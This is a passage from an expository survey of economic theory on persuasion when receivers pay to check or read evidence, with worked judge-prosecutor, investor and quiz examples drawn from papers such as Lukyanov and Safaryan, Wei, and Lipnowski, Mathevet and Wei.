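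The sender's payoff can also rise or fall as the fee drops. Once he has started to exploit the test, each further cut helps him, because the judge is willing to test weaker files. Matysková and Montes's result that the sender never gains from cheaper learning therefore doesn't hold for a rigid test.

### Evidence that costs the sender money

A sender who pays for his evidence has a simpler reason to supply less of it. The evidence may no longer earn back its cost. Research on this case has changed considerably. In *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking*, Lukyanov and Safaryan (2025) claimed that cheaper checking leads the sender to choose a strictly less informative signal, and they repeated the claim in February (Lukyanov and Safaryan 2026). In the model used in both versions, the sender wants the public's average action to exceed the true state by a fixed amount. He may stay silent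 but may not lie about anything verifiable. The claim was doubtful even for that model. Under the model's own formula, the sender does best when the public is certain of the state, whatever checking costs, so without the rule about verifiable claims he would always reveal everything.

The October 2026 version, *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification*, replaces the model and finds that cheaper checks can make the sender's evidence either more or less informative. In the simplest case, all receivers accept at a posterior of 1/2 or above and lose 1 if they take the wrong action. As in the earlier example with private fees, each can buy a perfect check, but the fee is now equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1/r, so a higher r means cheaper checks. The model allows r up to 2, where the highest fee is 1/2 and a receiver at even odds always checks. The sender gets 1 for each acceptance,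 minus κ times the variance of the posteriors he produces. At a prior of 0.3, evidence that settled every case would produce posteriors with a variance of 0.21, which would reduce his payoff by 0.21κ per case.

A check can lose the sender an acceptance or gain him one. Suppose a favorable file leaves a receiver at a posterior μ of at least 1/2. A check is worth 1 − μ to her, so she buys one with probability r(1 − μ), and with probability 1 − μ it shows that the state is bad. The sender therefore loses an acceptance with probability r(1 − μ)². Lukyanov and Safaryan call these losses overturned acceptances. If an unfavorable file leaves her at a μ below 1/2, she checks with probability rμ, and with probability μ she finds that the state is good and accepts. These favorable discoveries gain him an acceptance with probability rμ². His payoff is the share of favorable files, plus favorable discoveries,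 minus overturned acceptances, minus the cost of his evidence.

When evidence is free (κ = 0), only overturned acceptances matter, because the sender's unfavorable files already prove that the state is bad. Without checks, the sender uses the prosecutor's original evidence and receivers accept in 60 percent of cases. At r = 1 he uses the same evidence, but receivers check half of the favorable files, and acceptance falls to 45 percent. At r = 2, the earlier example, he makes his favorable files 71 percent reliable, and acceptance falls to 35 percent. Across these three cases, the error probability falls from 0.30 to 0.15 to 0.05.

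### When the sender gives up

Cheaper checking can leave the receiver worse off if evidence is fairly expensive for the sender. The table shows results for κ = 2.4, again with a prior of 0.3. The sender's payoff is net of what he spends on evidence, and the receiver's is the probability that she is right minus what she spends on checks.

| r | Average fee | Posteriors the sender produces | Checks per case | Error probability | Receiver's payoff | Sender's payoff |
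|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.36 | 0 and 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.090 | 0.805 | 0.246 |
| 1.6 | 0.31 | 0 and 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.060 | 0.820 | 0.216 |
| 1.8 | 0.28 | 0.09 and 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.063 | 0.818 | 0.188 |
| 1.9 | 0.26 | 0.18 and 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.085 | 0.808 | 0.178 |
| 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.30 (no evidence) | 0.60 | 0.120 | 0.790 | 0.180 |

As r rises from 1.4 to 2, receivers check 60% of cases instead of 42%, yet their error probability rises from 0.09 to 0.12. They spend less on checks in total, but the saving is too small to offset the extra errors, and the sender is worse off too.

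The original evidence costs the sender 0.144 per case. At r = 1.4, it raises the acceptance rate from the 13 percent he would get through favorable discoveries if he showed nothing to 39 percent. That gain of 0.26 is well above the cost. At r = 2, the same evidence would get him only 30 percent, because every receiver at even odds would check, and showing nothing would get him 18 percent. The gain of 0.12 no longer covers the cost, so he stops producing evidence.

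The receivers lose the sender's evidence, and their own checks don't replace it. At r = 1.4, that evidence identifies forty bad cases in every hundred without any checking by the receivers, who can concentrate their checks on the other sixty. At r = 2, they have to start from the prior in every case. They check 60 percent of cases and reject the rest, 30 percent of which are good. They end up certain of the state in only 60 percent of cases, down from 82 percent when they had both the sender's evidence and their own checks.

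These figures are averages over fees, but no receiver gains even when we compare receivers at the same point in the fee distribution before and after the change. Those with the lowest fees now check every case instead of 60 percent of them, and the extra checks cost them more than the lower fee saves. Those with the highest fees never check the cases the sender leaves open, and are wrong 30 percent of the time both before and after the change.

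Cheaper checks help the receivers up to r = 1.6, because the sender doesn't change his evidence. Beyond that, he makes his unfavorable files less conclusive, which costs him less and leaves more room for favorable discoveries. Most of the harm comes at the end, when he withdraws the last of his evidence.

Lukyanov and Safaryan prove that cheaper checking can leave receivers worse off at any prior π below 1/2. If κ is between 2 and 4(1 − π), and r starts between 4π and 4 − κ, raising r to 2 leaves receivers with less information and a lower payoff, even though they check more. At a prior of 0.3 and κ = 2.4, r has to start between 1.2 and 1.6.

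### When both sides gain

When evidence is even more expensive, the sender can gain from cheaper checks. At κ = 10, he already supplies little evidence at r = 1, where 15 percent of his files are favorable and an unfavorable file leaves receivers with a posterior of 0.264, only slightly below the prior. At r = 1.2, only 6 percent of his files are favorable, and the unfavorable posterior is 0.287. His evidence is less informative, but his payoff rises from 0.101 to 0.110.

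The sender gains by saving on evidence, which costs him 0.071 per case at r = 1 and 0.026 at r = 1.2. His acceptance rate falls from 17 to 14 percent because he loses many favorable files, even though favorable discoveries rise from about 6 to 9 in a hundred cases. At this prior, Lukyanov and Safaryan's condition implies that a sender who still supplies evidence of this kind gains from cheaper checks exactly when his unfavorable files leave receivers above 0.25.

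The receivers gain too. Their error probability falls from 0.203 to 0.189, and their payoff rises from 0.749 to 0.756. The sender's evidence was so weak that having less of it hardly hurts them. The sender supplies less evidence at both κ = 10 and κ = 2.4, but the receivers gain in the first case and lose in the second. The change in disclosure alone therefore doesn't show whether cheaper checking helps them.

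A sender responds to cheaper checks with better evidence only when κ is below 2, and with worse evidence only when κ is above 2. Making favorable files more reliable benefits the sender only if 3r is greater than κ + 4, while making unfavorable files less conclusive does so only if r + κ is greater than 4. Since r can't exceed 2, the first condition requires κ to be below 2 and the second requires it to be above 2.

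Making evidence cheaper for the sender is safer for receivers than making checks cheaper. Lukyanov and Safaryan show that for r below 2, a lower κ never makes the sender's evidence less informative or increases the receivers' total loss. For example, at r = 1.9, reducing κ from 2.4 to 1.9 restores the sender's original evidence and cuts the error probability from 0.085 to 0.015. A court worried about weak prosecution files might therefore do better to pay for the prosecutor's forensic tests than to subsidize the judge's investigator.

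### Receivers with different standards

The boundary at κ = 2 depends on all receivers having the same threshold for acceptance, but in a real audience some people need more convincing than others. Lukyanov and Safaryan first consider thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a posterior of 0.3, the 30 percent of receivers with thresholds below 0.3 accept. If everyone learned the truth, they would all accept when the state was good, which has a probability of 0.3, so the average acceptance rate would still be 30 percent. The rate is also the same when only some receivers check, because checking loses the sender as many acceptances as it gains him on average. Evidence doesn't change the average rate either, so he supplies none if it costs him anything.

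They then study thresholds that cluster around 1/2, with a parameter α that measures how closely. At α = 0 the thresholds are evenly spread, and at α = 1 they form a broad hump. The sender's choice of evidence depends on κ and α only through the ratio κ/α. With a prior of 0.3, cheaper checks make his evidence more informative if this ratio is below about 0.22 and less informative if it is higher, until he stops supplying any. For the broad hump, the effect of cheaper checks therefore reverses at about one-ninth of the evidence cost at which it reverses when everyone has the same threshold.

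If the prior is below about 0.18, cheaper checks can also have the opposite effect on a sender with very expensive evidence, by making it worth producing when it was not before. At a prior of 0.1 and a ratio of 2.8, for example, he starts to produce evidence only when r reaches about 0.58.

The harm at κ = 2.4 does not require identical receivers. Lukyanov and Safaryan prove that if thresholds vary only slightly around 1/2, receivers at every threshold can end up less informed and worse off on average. They do not prove this for widely varying thresholds, so the result applies best to audiences whose members have similar standards, such as a panel that follows a common rule.

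### Receivers who share what they find

One could make the results of checks easier to share instead of making checks cheaper. In Lukyanov and Safaryan's model of sharing, each receiver's finding reaches each of the others with probability ρ before they act. The receivers all decide at the same time whether to check, so nobody can wait to see what the others find.

Receivers who share what they find check less, since each may learn the truth from someone else. Levkun's two fact-checkers leave work to each other in much the same way. Suppose two receivers are at even odds and r = 1.8. Each checks with probability 0.9 if they don't share and 0.47 if they share everything. With sharing, each learns the truth, from her own check or the other's, with probability 0.72. Sharing raises her error probability from 0.05 to 0.14 but cuts her spending on checks from 0.225 to 0.062. She is better off,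 because her total loss falls from 0.275 to 0.20.

Lukyanov and Safaryan show that, with the evidence held fixed, wider sharing always raises receivers' average welfare. Sharing reduces the information they end up with only if each receiver checks more than half the time. If they check less often, sharing also makes them better informed.

For low priors and small values of ρ, Lukyanov and Safaryan also find cases in which cheaper checks lead the sender to disclose less, while wider sharing leads him to disclose more. He gains from both changes. As the audience grows, he eventually discloses nothing if evidence costs him anything, but the average loss per receiver approaches zero because a few checks inform nearly everyone. This conclusion assumes that any finding can reach the whole audience, and might not hold if each person shared only with a few friends.

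### What rules harm out

Cheaper checks can't hurt a receiver if the sender doesn't respond to them, either because he has already fixed his evidence or because he doesn't know that her costs have fallen. For the same reason, receivers may not avoid the harm by themselves. In a large audience, one person's fee has almost no effect on the public evidence, so each receiver would accept a cheaper check even when giving one to everyone would leave them all worse off.

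The receiver also cannot be worse off if the sender responds with evidence that is no less informative than before. He does so when there are two states and two actions, his evidence is free, and the receiver can either learn flexibly at a known cost or buy a perfect check at a known fee. For flexible learning, Matysková and Montes's mild extra conditions must also hold. If fees are private and evenly spread, and all receivers have a threshold of 1/2, the sender's evidence stays at least as informative as long as κ is below 2.

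If the check is perfect, the receiver can always check every case, so her total loss can't exceed the fee, whatever the sender does. A price cut that takes the average fee below her current total loss therefore leaves her better off on average. At κ = 2.4 and r = 1.4, receivers lose 0.195 per case, counting both errors and fees. Cutting the average fee from 0.36 to 0.25 hurts them, but cutting it to anything below 0.195 would help.

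An imperfect test offers no such guarantee, because it leaves errors even when it is free. The investor does have this guarantee, because she can become certain at a cost of 0.693λ. Without learning, her loss is 2, so access to learning is sure to help her if λ is below about 2.9. In fact, it helps her at any λ below 5.997.

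## What changes when the receiver pays to read the sender's own evidence?

A judge with no investigator can rely only on the prosecutor's file. If reading it takes any time or effort, his original evidence isn't worth reading, so she acquits everyone. To get her to read the file, he has to make it more useful to her.

### A flat fee for opening the file

Suppose the judge must pay a fee f to read the file, and she knows how the prosecutor investigated before she decides. He still does best to incriminate every guilty defendant. If she convicts a share P of all defendants, her only errors are the P − 0.3 who are innocent, so reading gives her a payoff of 1 − (P − 0.3) − f. This has to be at least the 0.7 she gets by acquitting everyone, which means that P can't exceed 0.6 − f. For any prior below 1/2 and any fee up to π, the same steps give

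sender's gain = π − f.

With a reading fee of 0.1, the prosecutor incriminates 20 innocent people out of every 100 defendants instead of 30, and his gain falls from 0.3 to 0.2. A higher fee would reduce it further. If the receiver could instead pay 0.1 for a perfect check, the prosecutor's gain would be 0.033, and it would rise with the price of the check.

The judge makes fewer errors as the fee for reading the file rises, until at a fee of 0.3 the file has to show for certain whether each defendant is guilty, and she makes none. Above 0.3 no file is worth opening, so she goes back to acquitting thirty guilty people in every hundred cases. Lowering the fee from 0.35 to 0.3 therefore eliminates her errors, but lowering it further to 0.1 brings some of them back. Her payoff after paying the fee is 0.70 throughout, because the prosecutor makes the file just informative enough to be worth opening.

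### A judge who can skim

Most readers can choose how much of the evidence to read. A doctor with a clinical trial report, for example, can study the tables, read the abstract or glance at the title. *Persuasion under costly learning* (Wei, 2021) studies a receiver who can read as much or as little as she likes, in a setting with two states and two actions. *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (Jain and Whitmeyer, 2020) uses the same account of attention, in which the receiver sees the sender's experiment and picks any noisier version of it. She pays for what she learns about the state, so a noisier version costs less, and adding the noise is free.

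Let the price of learning be λ, with a Shannon cost, and let the prosecutor's files leave the judge at a posterior of l or h, where l is below 1/2 and h is above it. She could read every file properly. She could also save effort by letting a few of the incriminating files slip in among the exculpatory ones. On each file she treats this way, she acquits where she would have convicted, so her chance of being right falls from h to 1 − h, a loss of 2h − 1. What she saves depends on how far apart the two beliefs are. The right measure is the relative entropy of h from l,

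D(h‖l) = h ln(h/l) + (1 − h) ln((1 − h)/(1 − l)),

which is zero when the two are equal and grows without limit as l approaches zero. For the first few files she lets slip, the saving is λD(h‖l) each. She therefore reads everything only if

2h − 1 ≥ λD(h‖l).

(A matching condition stops her from letting exculpatory files slip in among the incriminating ones, but it never binds in this example.)

As with checking, the prosecutor can supply whatever information the judge would have ended up with, so he loses nothing by using only evidence that she reads in full. He also needs only two kinds of file, since she won't pay to tell apart files that lead her to the same verdict. He therefore chooses l and h to maximize the probability of conviction, (0.3 − l)/(h − l), while the condition holds.

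The condition rules out his original design even if he makes the incriminating files stronger. When l is zero, D(h‖l) is infinite, so the judge always misses some incriminating files. With λ = 0.2, for example, if he offered files that would move her belief to 0 or 0.60 when read in full, she would read them carelessly enough to end up at 0.06 or 0.60. Unlike in the standard model, she is not certain when she acquits, because reading closely enough to be certain would take more effort than it is worth to her.

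### The running example with a reading cost

At λ = 0.2, the prosecutor's best evidence has l = 0.065 and h = 0.599. The left side of the condition is 2 × 0.599 − 1 = 0.198. The relative entropy is 0.991, and 0.2 × 0.991 is also 0.198, so the judge is just willing to read everything. Out of a hundred defendants, 44 look guilty, and about 26 of them are guilty and 18 are innocent. She acquits the other 56, about four of whom are guilty.

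The next table repeats the calculation for other values of λ. For comparison, its last column gives the conviction rate when the prosecutor's evidence is free to read and λ is instead the price of checking independently.

| Price of learning, λ | Posteriors the prosecutor produces | Probability of conviction | Error probability | Judge's payoff net of reading costs | Probability of conviction if λ is a checking price |
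|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0 and 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 and 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.06 and 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 and 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.27 and 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| 1.18 or more | She reads nothing | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.43 or more |

At λ = 0.5 the judge convicts fewer people than she would if she knew the truth, so the prosecutor's gain is slightly negative. He would do better if he could make her certain of the facts in every case, but she won't read enough for that.

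The receiver's payoff rises and then falls as λ grows. When λ is near zero, the prosecutor holds her to 0.70, as in the standard model. When λ is 1.18 or higher, she reads nothing and gets 0.70 by acquitting everyone. In between, reading raises her payoff by λD(0.3‖l), which is always positive and peaks at about 0.05 when λ is a little above 0.2.

The judge gets this surplus because she can skim. If she had to read each file in full or not at all, at the same Shannon cost with λ = 0.2, the prosecutor could convict about 55 percent of defendants and leave her with exactly 0.70. Because she can stop partway, every detail in the file has to be worth reading, not just the file as a whole.

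The example fits what is known of Wei's model. *Persuading an Inattentive and Privately Informed Receiver* (Dall'Ara, 2025) describes Wei's optimal evidence as binary and read with full attention. The abstract of an earlier version of Wei's paper, in the dissertation *Essays in Dynamic Games and Information Economics*, gives further results. The sender distorts less than when reading is free, and he is always worse off with a less attentive receiver, as the example's falling conviction rates illustrate. The receiver takes in less information than she would if he disclosed everything. In the example, full disclosure at λ = 0.2 would raise the judge's payoff from 0.75 to 0.88.

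Wei also found that the amount of information the receiver processes can rise as well as fall as her cost increases. In the judge's case the rise is tiny. The entropy she removes by reading goes from 0.195 at a negligible cost to 0.196 at λ = 0.02, then drops to 0.18 at λ = 0.2 and 0.03 at λ = 1. The effect on her payoff is much easier to see. Linhares and Monte (2023), in *Stealth Startups, Clauses, and Add-ons*, credit Wei with showing that a little inattention is good for the receiver, because it commits her to ignoring the sender unless he tells her more than he otherwise would. This commitment is credible without a promise because ignoring a file that isn't worth her time is her best choice.

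A rule that made prosecution files easier to read could therefore backfire. If it cut λ from 0.2 to 0.05, the judge would convict ten more people in every hundred cases, and her error probability would rise from 0.21 to 0.26. She would spend less effort on each file, but the savings would not make up for the extra errors. If the files started out very hard to read, the same kind of rule would help everyone except the innocent defendants. Cutting λ from 1 to 0.2 raises both the conviction rate and the judge's payoff, but she then convicts about 18 innocent people in a hundred cases instead of two.

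### Paying to find out which message was sent

In Wei's model, the judge pays only for what she learns about guilt. In *Persuasion with Rational Inattention* (Bloedel and Segal, 2019), the receiver pays to learn which message the sender sent. Her cost has two parts, one for what she learns about the state and one for keeping track of any noise the sender has added.

Reading the prosecutor's original evidence in full costs 0.195λ in Wei's model and 0.673λ in Bloedel and Segal's. The extra 0.478λ arises because the prosecutor incriminates three in seven innocent defendants more or less at random, and the judge also has to take in which ones. Bloedel and Segal's cost may better describe the effort of reading a long report, where the reader has to get through the padding as well as the substance. Wei's suits a reader who can go straight to whatever bears on the decision.

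When reading the sender's message takes effort, the receiver sometimes misreads it. In most persuasion models, the sender can recommend an action, and he designs the recommendation so that she always wants to follow it. Bloedel and Segal (2021) point out in *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent* that this no longer works, because she would sometimes misread the recommendation.

In the judge example with λ = 0.2, the prosecutor's best files leave a careful reader with a probability of guilt of either 0 or 0.75. The judge convicts on 87 percent of the incriminating files and overlooks the rest, so the conviction rate is 35 percent, compared with 44 percent in Wei's version. Her payoff is 0.78 after reading costs. The prosecutor can make his exculpatory files conclusive because the judge adds the errors herself. He makes his incriminating files much stronger than the 0.50 that would be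 enough if reading were free, to give her a reason to read carefully. Bloedel and Segal report the same pattern for two states in general, and find that higher attention costs tend to make disclosure more informative.

### Simple messages and distracting ones

When there are more than two states, the sender also has to decide how much detail to give, and this depends on whether he wants the receiver to be right. Bloedel and Segal study a subordinate who can give his boss all the details or an executive summary. Suppose he wants the same decisions as the boss but doesn't bear the effort of reading. He still does best to withhold some detail. He describes low-stakes cases precisely, and lumps together those where the right decision matters moderately or a great deal. The boss then doesn't waste effort working out just how good a good project is, and is less likely to make the wrong decision.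 If the boss had a fixed capacity for attention, instead of being able to attend more closely by making more effort, full disclosure would always be best.

Even this subordinate needs commitment, because if he could choose his words after seeing the case, he would exaggerate to make sure the boss paid attention. The boss would learn to discount the exaggeration, and the subordinate could then convey at most which decision is right, but not how much it matters.

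A seller who wants a sale whatever the product's quality benefits from a different kind of detail. Under Bloedel and Segal's cost, the probability that a buyer accepts follows an S-shaped curve as quality rises. It is close to zero for terrible products, climbs steeply around the point where she is undecided, and flattens out near one. Among bad products, the probability rises faster as quality improves, so the seller gets more mistaken purchases by describing these products separately than by giving them all the same description.

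Suppose there are two equally common kinds of bad product, worth 0.1 and 0.3 less than the price. If λ = 0.1 and the buyer's overall rate of buying is held at one half, she mistakenly accepts the first kind 27 percent of the time and the second 5 percent, an average of 16 percent. If the seller described both kinds identically, as worth 0.2 less than the price, she would accept them 12 percent of the time. Separate descriptions help the seller because they leave the first kind close enough to the price for her to mistake it for a good product. For good products, the curve relating value to the chance of acceptance bends the other way, so the seller prefers a single message.

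So the seller gives the most detail about the products he and the buyer disagree about. She would learn a great deal from this detail if she read it carefully, and it helps him only because careful reading isn't worth the effort to her.

### When readers differ

Dall'Ara simplifies the reading decision to study an audience whose members differ. The receiver chooses an effort e between 0 and 1. With probability e she takes in the sender's message exactly, and otherwise she learns nothing from it. The sender doesn't know how burdensome she finds effort, or how good the state must be for her to accept.

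In Yang's online platform example, products of evenly spread quality cost 0.6, and the platform recommends everything above 0.2 if customers read for free and can't check. If reading the recommendation instead costs each customer 0.01, the platform has to raise its cutoff to 0.226, because reading is worth (1 − t)(t − 0.2)/2 to a customer when the cutoff is t. Sales fall from 80 to 77.4 percent of products. At a reading cost of 0.05 the cutoff would be 0.355. At 0.08 the platform could recommend only products that are worth the price, and at any higher cost customers would neither read nor buy.

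A reading cost of 0.01 hurts the platform much less than the same fee for Yang's check, which cut sales to 51.6 percent.

Dall'Ara's customers also have different standards. Suppose the cutoff is 0.226 and the platform describes the products below it exactly. Reading is worth 0.087 to a customer who will buy anything of quality 0.5 or more. It is worth 0.010 to one who insists on 0.6 and nothing to one who insists on 0.7, since recommended products average only 0.61. A customer who would accept 0.1 gains just 0.005, because she would usually buy anyway. If reading takes effort worth 0.01, only customers who could be swayed will read the message, and the platform can't win over anyone else however it words the message.

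Dall'Ara proves that the value of reading always peaks for people whose standard equals the average quality. More informative messages attract more effort, and the two reinforce each other. Dall'Ara connects this to evidence that people are more aware of products with more informative advertisements (Honka and colleagues, 2017; Tsai and Honka, 2021).

If customers' standards cluster around a single most common value, the sender's best policy is upper censorship, which means revealing the exact quality of everything below a cutoff and sending one vague favorable message about everything above it. Exact descriptions of mediocre products still win over undemanding customers, while the vague message helps sell decent products by grouping them with the best ones. Dall'Ara also shows that an equilibrium policy of this kind reveals more when attention has a small cost than when it is free. A single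 report for everyone can achieve whatever the sender could achieve by letting customers choose from a menu of reports.

The best policy changes if the sender also wants attention for its own sake, like the owner of a politically controlled newspaper who cares about circulation. He may then use two vague messages for the high states, such as "good" and "excellent", instead of one. The extra message lets him separately adjust how many people read and how many of those readers he persuades.

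### Two senders and one reader

The receiver's inattention can benefit her even more when senders compete. In Jain and Whitmeyer's model, two drug companies each decide how much to reveal about their own product, and a doctor must prescribe one of them. She visits the companies one after the other and reads as much of each company's information as she wants. Jain and Whitmeyer cite an estimate by Alper and colleagues (2004) that a doctor would need six hundred hours to skim one month's research relevant to general practice.

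If reading takes her enough effort, she plans to read about only one of the drugs. If it looks good, she prescribes it, and if not, she prescribes the other without reading about it. If the company she plans to read about holds something back, she can read about its rival instead and choose just as well, so the company is no more likely to win the prescription. Jain and Whitmeyer show that both companies are then willing to supply as much information as she would choose if she controlled it herself, whereas a single company would restrict what she could learn.

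When attention is free or nearly free, this reasoning fails, and full disclosure by both companies is not an equilibrium. The doctor would want to read about both drugs, so information about one is a weaker substitute for information about the other, and a company can gain by holding some back. As in Wei's model, some inattention leads to better evidence, but here the reason is that the doctor can turn her attention to the other drug. The result doesn't require the two drugs to look equally promising at the start, but it can fail if one looks much more promising than the other.

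### Listening over time

So far the receiver has decided once how much to read, but a sender often gets several attempts to persuade. *Receiver Inattention and Persuading to Be Persuaded* (Zhang, 2024) describes a model by Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2023) in which a message that would change the receiver's mind may fail to arrive on any given attempt, so the sender has to persuade in stages and keep the receiver engaged. Dall'Ara lists this model and one by Liao (2021) among those with two states and costly attention that focus on how information flows over time.

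Zhang argues that a sender may choose to persuade slowly, rather than being forced to by the listener's limits. In Zhang's example, Alice, a startup founder, pitches to Bob, an investor, in an elevator. Both think her idea is equally likely to be worth a billion dollars or nothing. She wants 0.6 billion, so Bob has to be at least 60 percent sure that the idea is worth a billion. With unlimited time, she could persuade him with probability 5/6, but that pitch is too complicated for an elevator.

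Two shorter pitches would fit. Pitch A impresses Bob with probability 0.8 if the idea is good and 0.2 if it is bad, so it succeeds half the time. Pitch B impresses him with probability 0.6 if the idea is good and 0.2 if it is bad, so it succeeds only 40 percent of the time. If she has one chance, she should use A. But if A fails, Bob is only 20 percent sure that the idea is good, and neither pitch could then bring him to 60 percent. If she starts with B and it fails, he is still 33 percent sure, and pitch A then succeeds at a second meeting with probability 0.4. Her overall probability of success is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64.

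Bob would do better if he could rule out a second meeting. His expected profit is 100 million dollars when Alice has one chance and uses A, but only 76 million when she opens with B and follows with A, even though he hears two pitches. His error probability also rises, from 0.20 to 0.22. Once B has failed, however, hearing her again is worth 27 million to him, so he would find it hard to refuse.

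Zhang finds that the listener's inattention limits how persuasive the sender can be, no matter how many attempts he has. If a failed pitch also makes the listener less patient, the sender has to be more careful about what he reveals in his first pitch.

### Senders who set the receiver's cost

A sender can often decide how hard his material is to read. A company can write a contract in plain language or bury the important clause on page forty, and a litigant can answer a request for documents with a mass of irrelevant ones. The prosecutor in Wei's model would make his file as easy to read as possible, because he designs the evidence himself and is always worse off with a less attentive judge.

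Linhares and Monte reach a different conclusion because their sender can't design any evidence. He only sets how costly it is to learn about the state, and the receiver then chooses what to learn, at a Shannon cost. A higher cost might represent restricted access, a short deadline or a pile of irrelevant documents.

Linhares and Monte's main example is a startup founder deciding how open to be with an investor. The investor gains B from investing if the technology is disruptive and loses C if it isn't. She invests without learning anything if her prior that it is disruptive is at least C/(B + C). A founder facing an investor this optimistic should keep the company completely secret, or in "stealth mode". Linhares and Monte mention CNEX Labs, a semiconductor company that raised over 38 million dollars in under five years with a one-line website.

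If the investor is more skeptical, the founder has to let her learn something, and the best price of learning depends on which mistake is worse for her. Suppose that B is 2, C is 1 and the prior is 0.3, a little below the 1/3 at which she would invest without learning anything. If learning is free, she invests only when the technology is disruptive, which is 30 percent of the time. If the founder sets the price at 1.25, she invests about 37 percent of the time, because missing a success is worse for her than backing a failure, so she errs toward investing when learning is costly.

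With equal stakes and the same prior, as in the judge's case, the sender gains nothing by obscuring the facts. A judge who has to learn everything for herself convicts less often as learning gets harder, so a prosecutor who could control only that difficulty would remove it entirely. Obscuring the facts helps a sender only if a receiver who doesn't understand them tends to choose what the sender wants.

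This gives regulators a way to discourage obfuscation without specifying what companies must disclose. Linhares and Monte note that mandatory disclosure often fails because customers get lost in the extra clauses. In one of their applications, a policy that at first seems to hurt consumers leads firms to simplify their information, because customers who find it too hard to process may not buy. *Persuasion through information cost design* (Xu, 2025) also treats the cost of information as a tool of persuasion.

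The founder in Linhares and Monte's model sets the price of learning before she knows whether her technology works. If she already knew, an investor could draw conclusions from her secrecy, because founders with good news would have less reason to hide it. The assumption is more plausible for a new company with an untested product than for a manufacturer who knows exactly what the replacement ink costs.

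## Should a well-meaning sender withhold information from an inattentive receiver?

Most senders who withhold evidence or make it harder to use do so because they want a particular decision. The subordinate in Bloedel and Segal's work is an exception, because he leaves out detail even though he wants his boss to decide correctly. In *Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) ask when such a sender should withhold information.

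### A sender who doesn't count the effort

In this model, the sender cares only about how good the receiver's decision is. A teacher, for example, may want her student to do well in an exam and not mind how tired he gets. The receiver cares about both the decision and the effort of taking in the evidence.

That difference is enough to create a conflict. The receiver stops reading when a little more accuracy is no longer worth the effort to her, but the sender would still like her to go on. He can only choose what there is to read, and, as in Wei's model, she can then choose any noisier version of it. Leaving something out helps him only if it prevents her preferred way of skimming and she learns more from the next best way.

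### Why one issue is not enough

Lipnowski and colleagues prove that full information is best for the sender in every decision problem if and only if there is a single issue. An issue here means a dimension of information, as *Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei 2022) explains. With two states, one number describes the receiver's beliefs, so there is one issue. With three states, describing them takes two numbers, and the receiver must choose which aspect of the state to learn about as well as how much to learn.

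When there are two states, a well-meaning sender should reveal everything, because extra evidence never leads the receiver to learn less. Suppose that incomplete evidence leads a receiver with a prior of 0.3 to read until her posterior is either 0.2 or 0.7. If the sender provides the rest of the evidence too, she won't settle for less on both sides, because she could have done that before and chose not to. She also has no reason to go further on one side and less far on the other, ending at 0.25 or 0.9. More conclusive bad news is rarer, so going down to 0.2 instead of 0.25 means she gets good news more often, and she now gains more from good news than before. If it was worth going down to 0.2 when good news took her to 0.7, it is still worth it when good news takes her to 0.9.

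A court clerk who wanted only correct verdicts would therefore put everything in the judge's file. With a Shannon cost and λ = 0.5, the judge would then be wrong in 12 percent of cases, the same as when she learns alone, and the clerk could not lower that figure by leaving anything out.

This argument holds only if the judge can skim. If she had to read the whole file or none of it, complete evidence would have an attention cost of 0.611 × 0.5, or about 0.306. That is slightly more than the 0.3 she would gain by avoiding errors, so she would not read the file and would be wrong in 30 percent of cases. The clerk could then help by making the file slightly less conclusive. If the new version left her wrong in three cases per thousand, its attention cost would be about 0.295 and she would gain 0.297, so she would read it.

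For the other half of the theorem, a single example with three states is enough to show that full information can fail.

### A quiz with three possible answers

In the 2022 paper, a teacher prepares a student for an exam that somebody else has set. Each exam statement is true, false or uncertain, coded as 1, −1 and 0 respectively. The student can answer with any number between −1 and 1, and his loss is the squared distance between his answer and the correct one. Average squared error therefore replaces the error probability.

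The student's effort is λ times the sum of the squared changes in his three probabilities when he studies. With two states, this is the same as making effort proportional to the fall in residual variance instead of the fall in entropy.

Suppose there are ninety statements, thirty of each kind, and λ is 1. If the student learns nothing, he answers 0 every time and his average error is 2/3. Learning that a particular statement is true moves his beliefs from one third each to certainty, a squared distance of 4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9 = 2/3. Learning everything would therefore require effort of 2/3, leaving him no better off than if he learned nothing.

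If the teacher shows him everything, he sorts the statements into two piles of forty-five. One has all the true statements and half the uncertain ones, and the other has all the false statements and the rest of the uncertain ones. He answers 2/3 for the first pile and −2/3 for the second. His average error and his effort are both 0.222. He makes no effort to find out which statements are uncertain, so he still thinks each one has a one in three chance of being uncertain.

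Now suppose the teacher lists all the uncertain statements as true. The student knows that she does this, so it doesn't deceive him. He learns which thirty statements are false and answers −1 for those. For the other sixty he answers 1/2, and his average error falls to 0.167. He can no longer tell true statements from uncertain ones, whose correct answers differ by 1, but he can now tell false statements from the rest, whose correct answers differ from theirs by 1.5 on average.

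He would prefer to go back to his two even piles, but he can't. He would have to move half of the uncertain statements to the false pile, and he can no longer tell the uncertain statements from the true ones. He can only study the teacher's version, in full or in part, or ignore it. If he studies it in full, the effort adds 0.333 to the loss from his errors, for a total of 0.5, which is less than the 0.667 he would lose by ignoring it.

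### What the student is willing to read in full

As in Wei's model, the sender needs to consider only evidence that the receiver will read in full. With quadratic payoffs, there is a simple test for whether the receiver will do so.

Take two messages that would lead the student to different answers. If he stops telling them apart, his error rises in proportion to the squared distance between the two answers, and his effort falls in proportion to λ times the squared distance between the two beliefs. The factor of proportion is the same in both cases, since it depends only on how often the messages occur. He therefore keeps the messages apart as long as

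(distance between answers)² ≥ λ × (distance between beliefs)².

Lipnowski and colleagues prove that if every pair of messages with adjacent answers passes this check, the student reads everything.

The test gives three limits in the quiz:

| Distinction | Squared distance between answers | Squared distance between beliefs | Worth learning if λ is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | 4 | 2 | 2 |
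| True or uncertain | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| False or "true or uncertain" | 2.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

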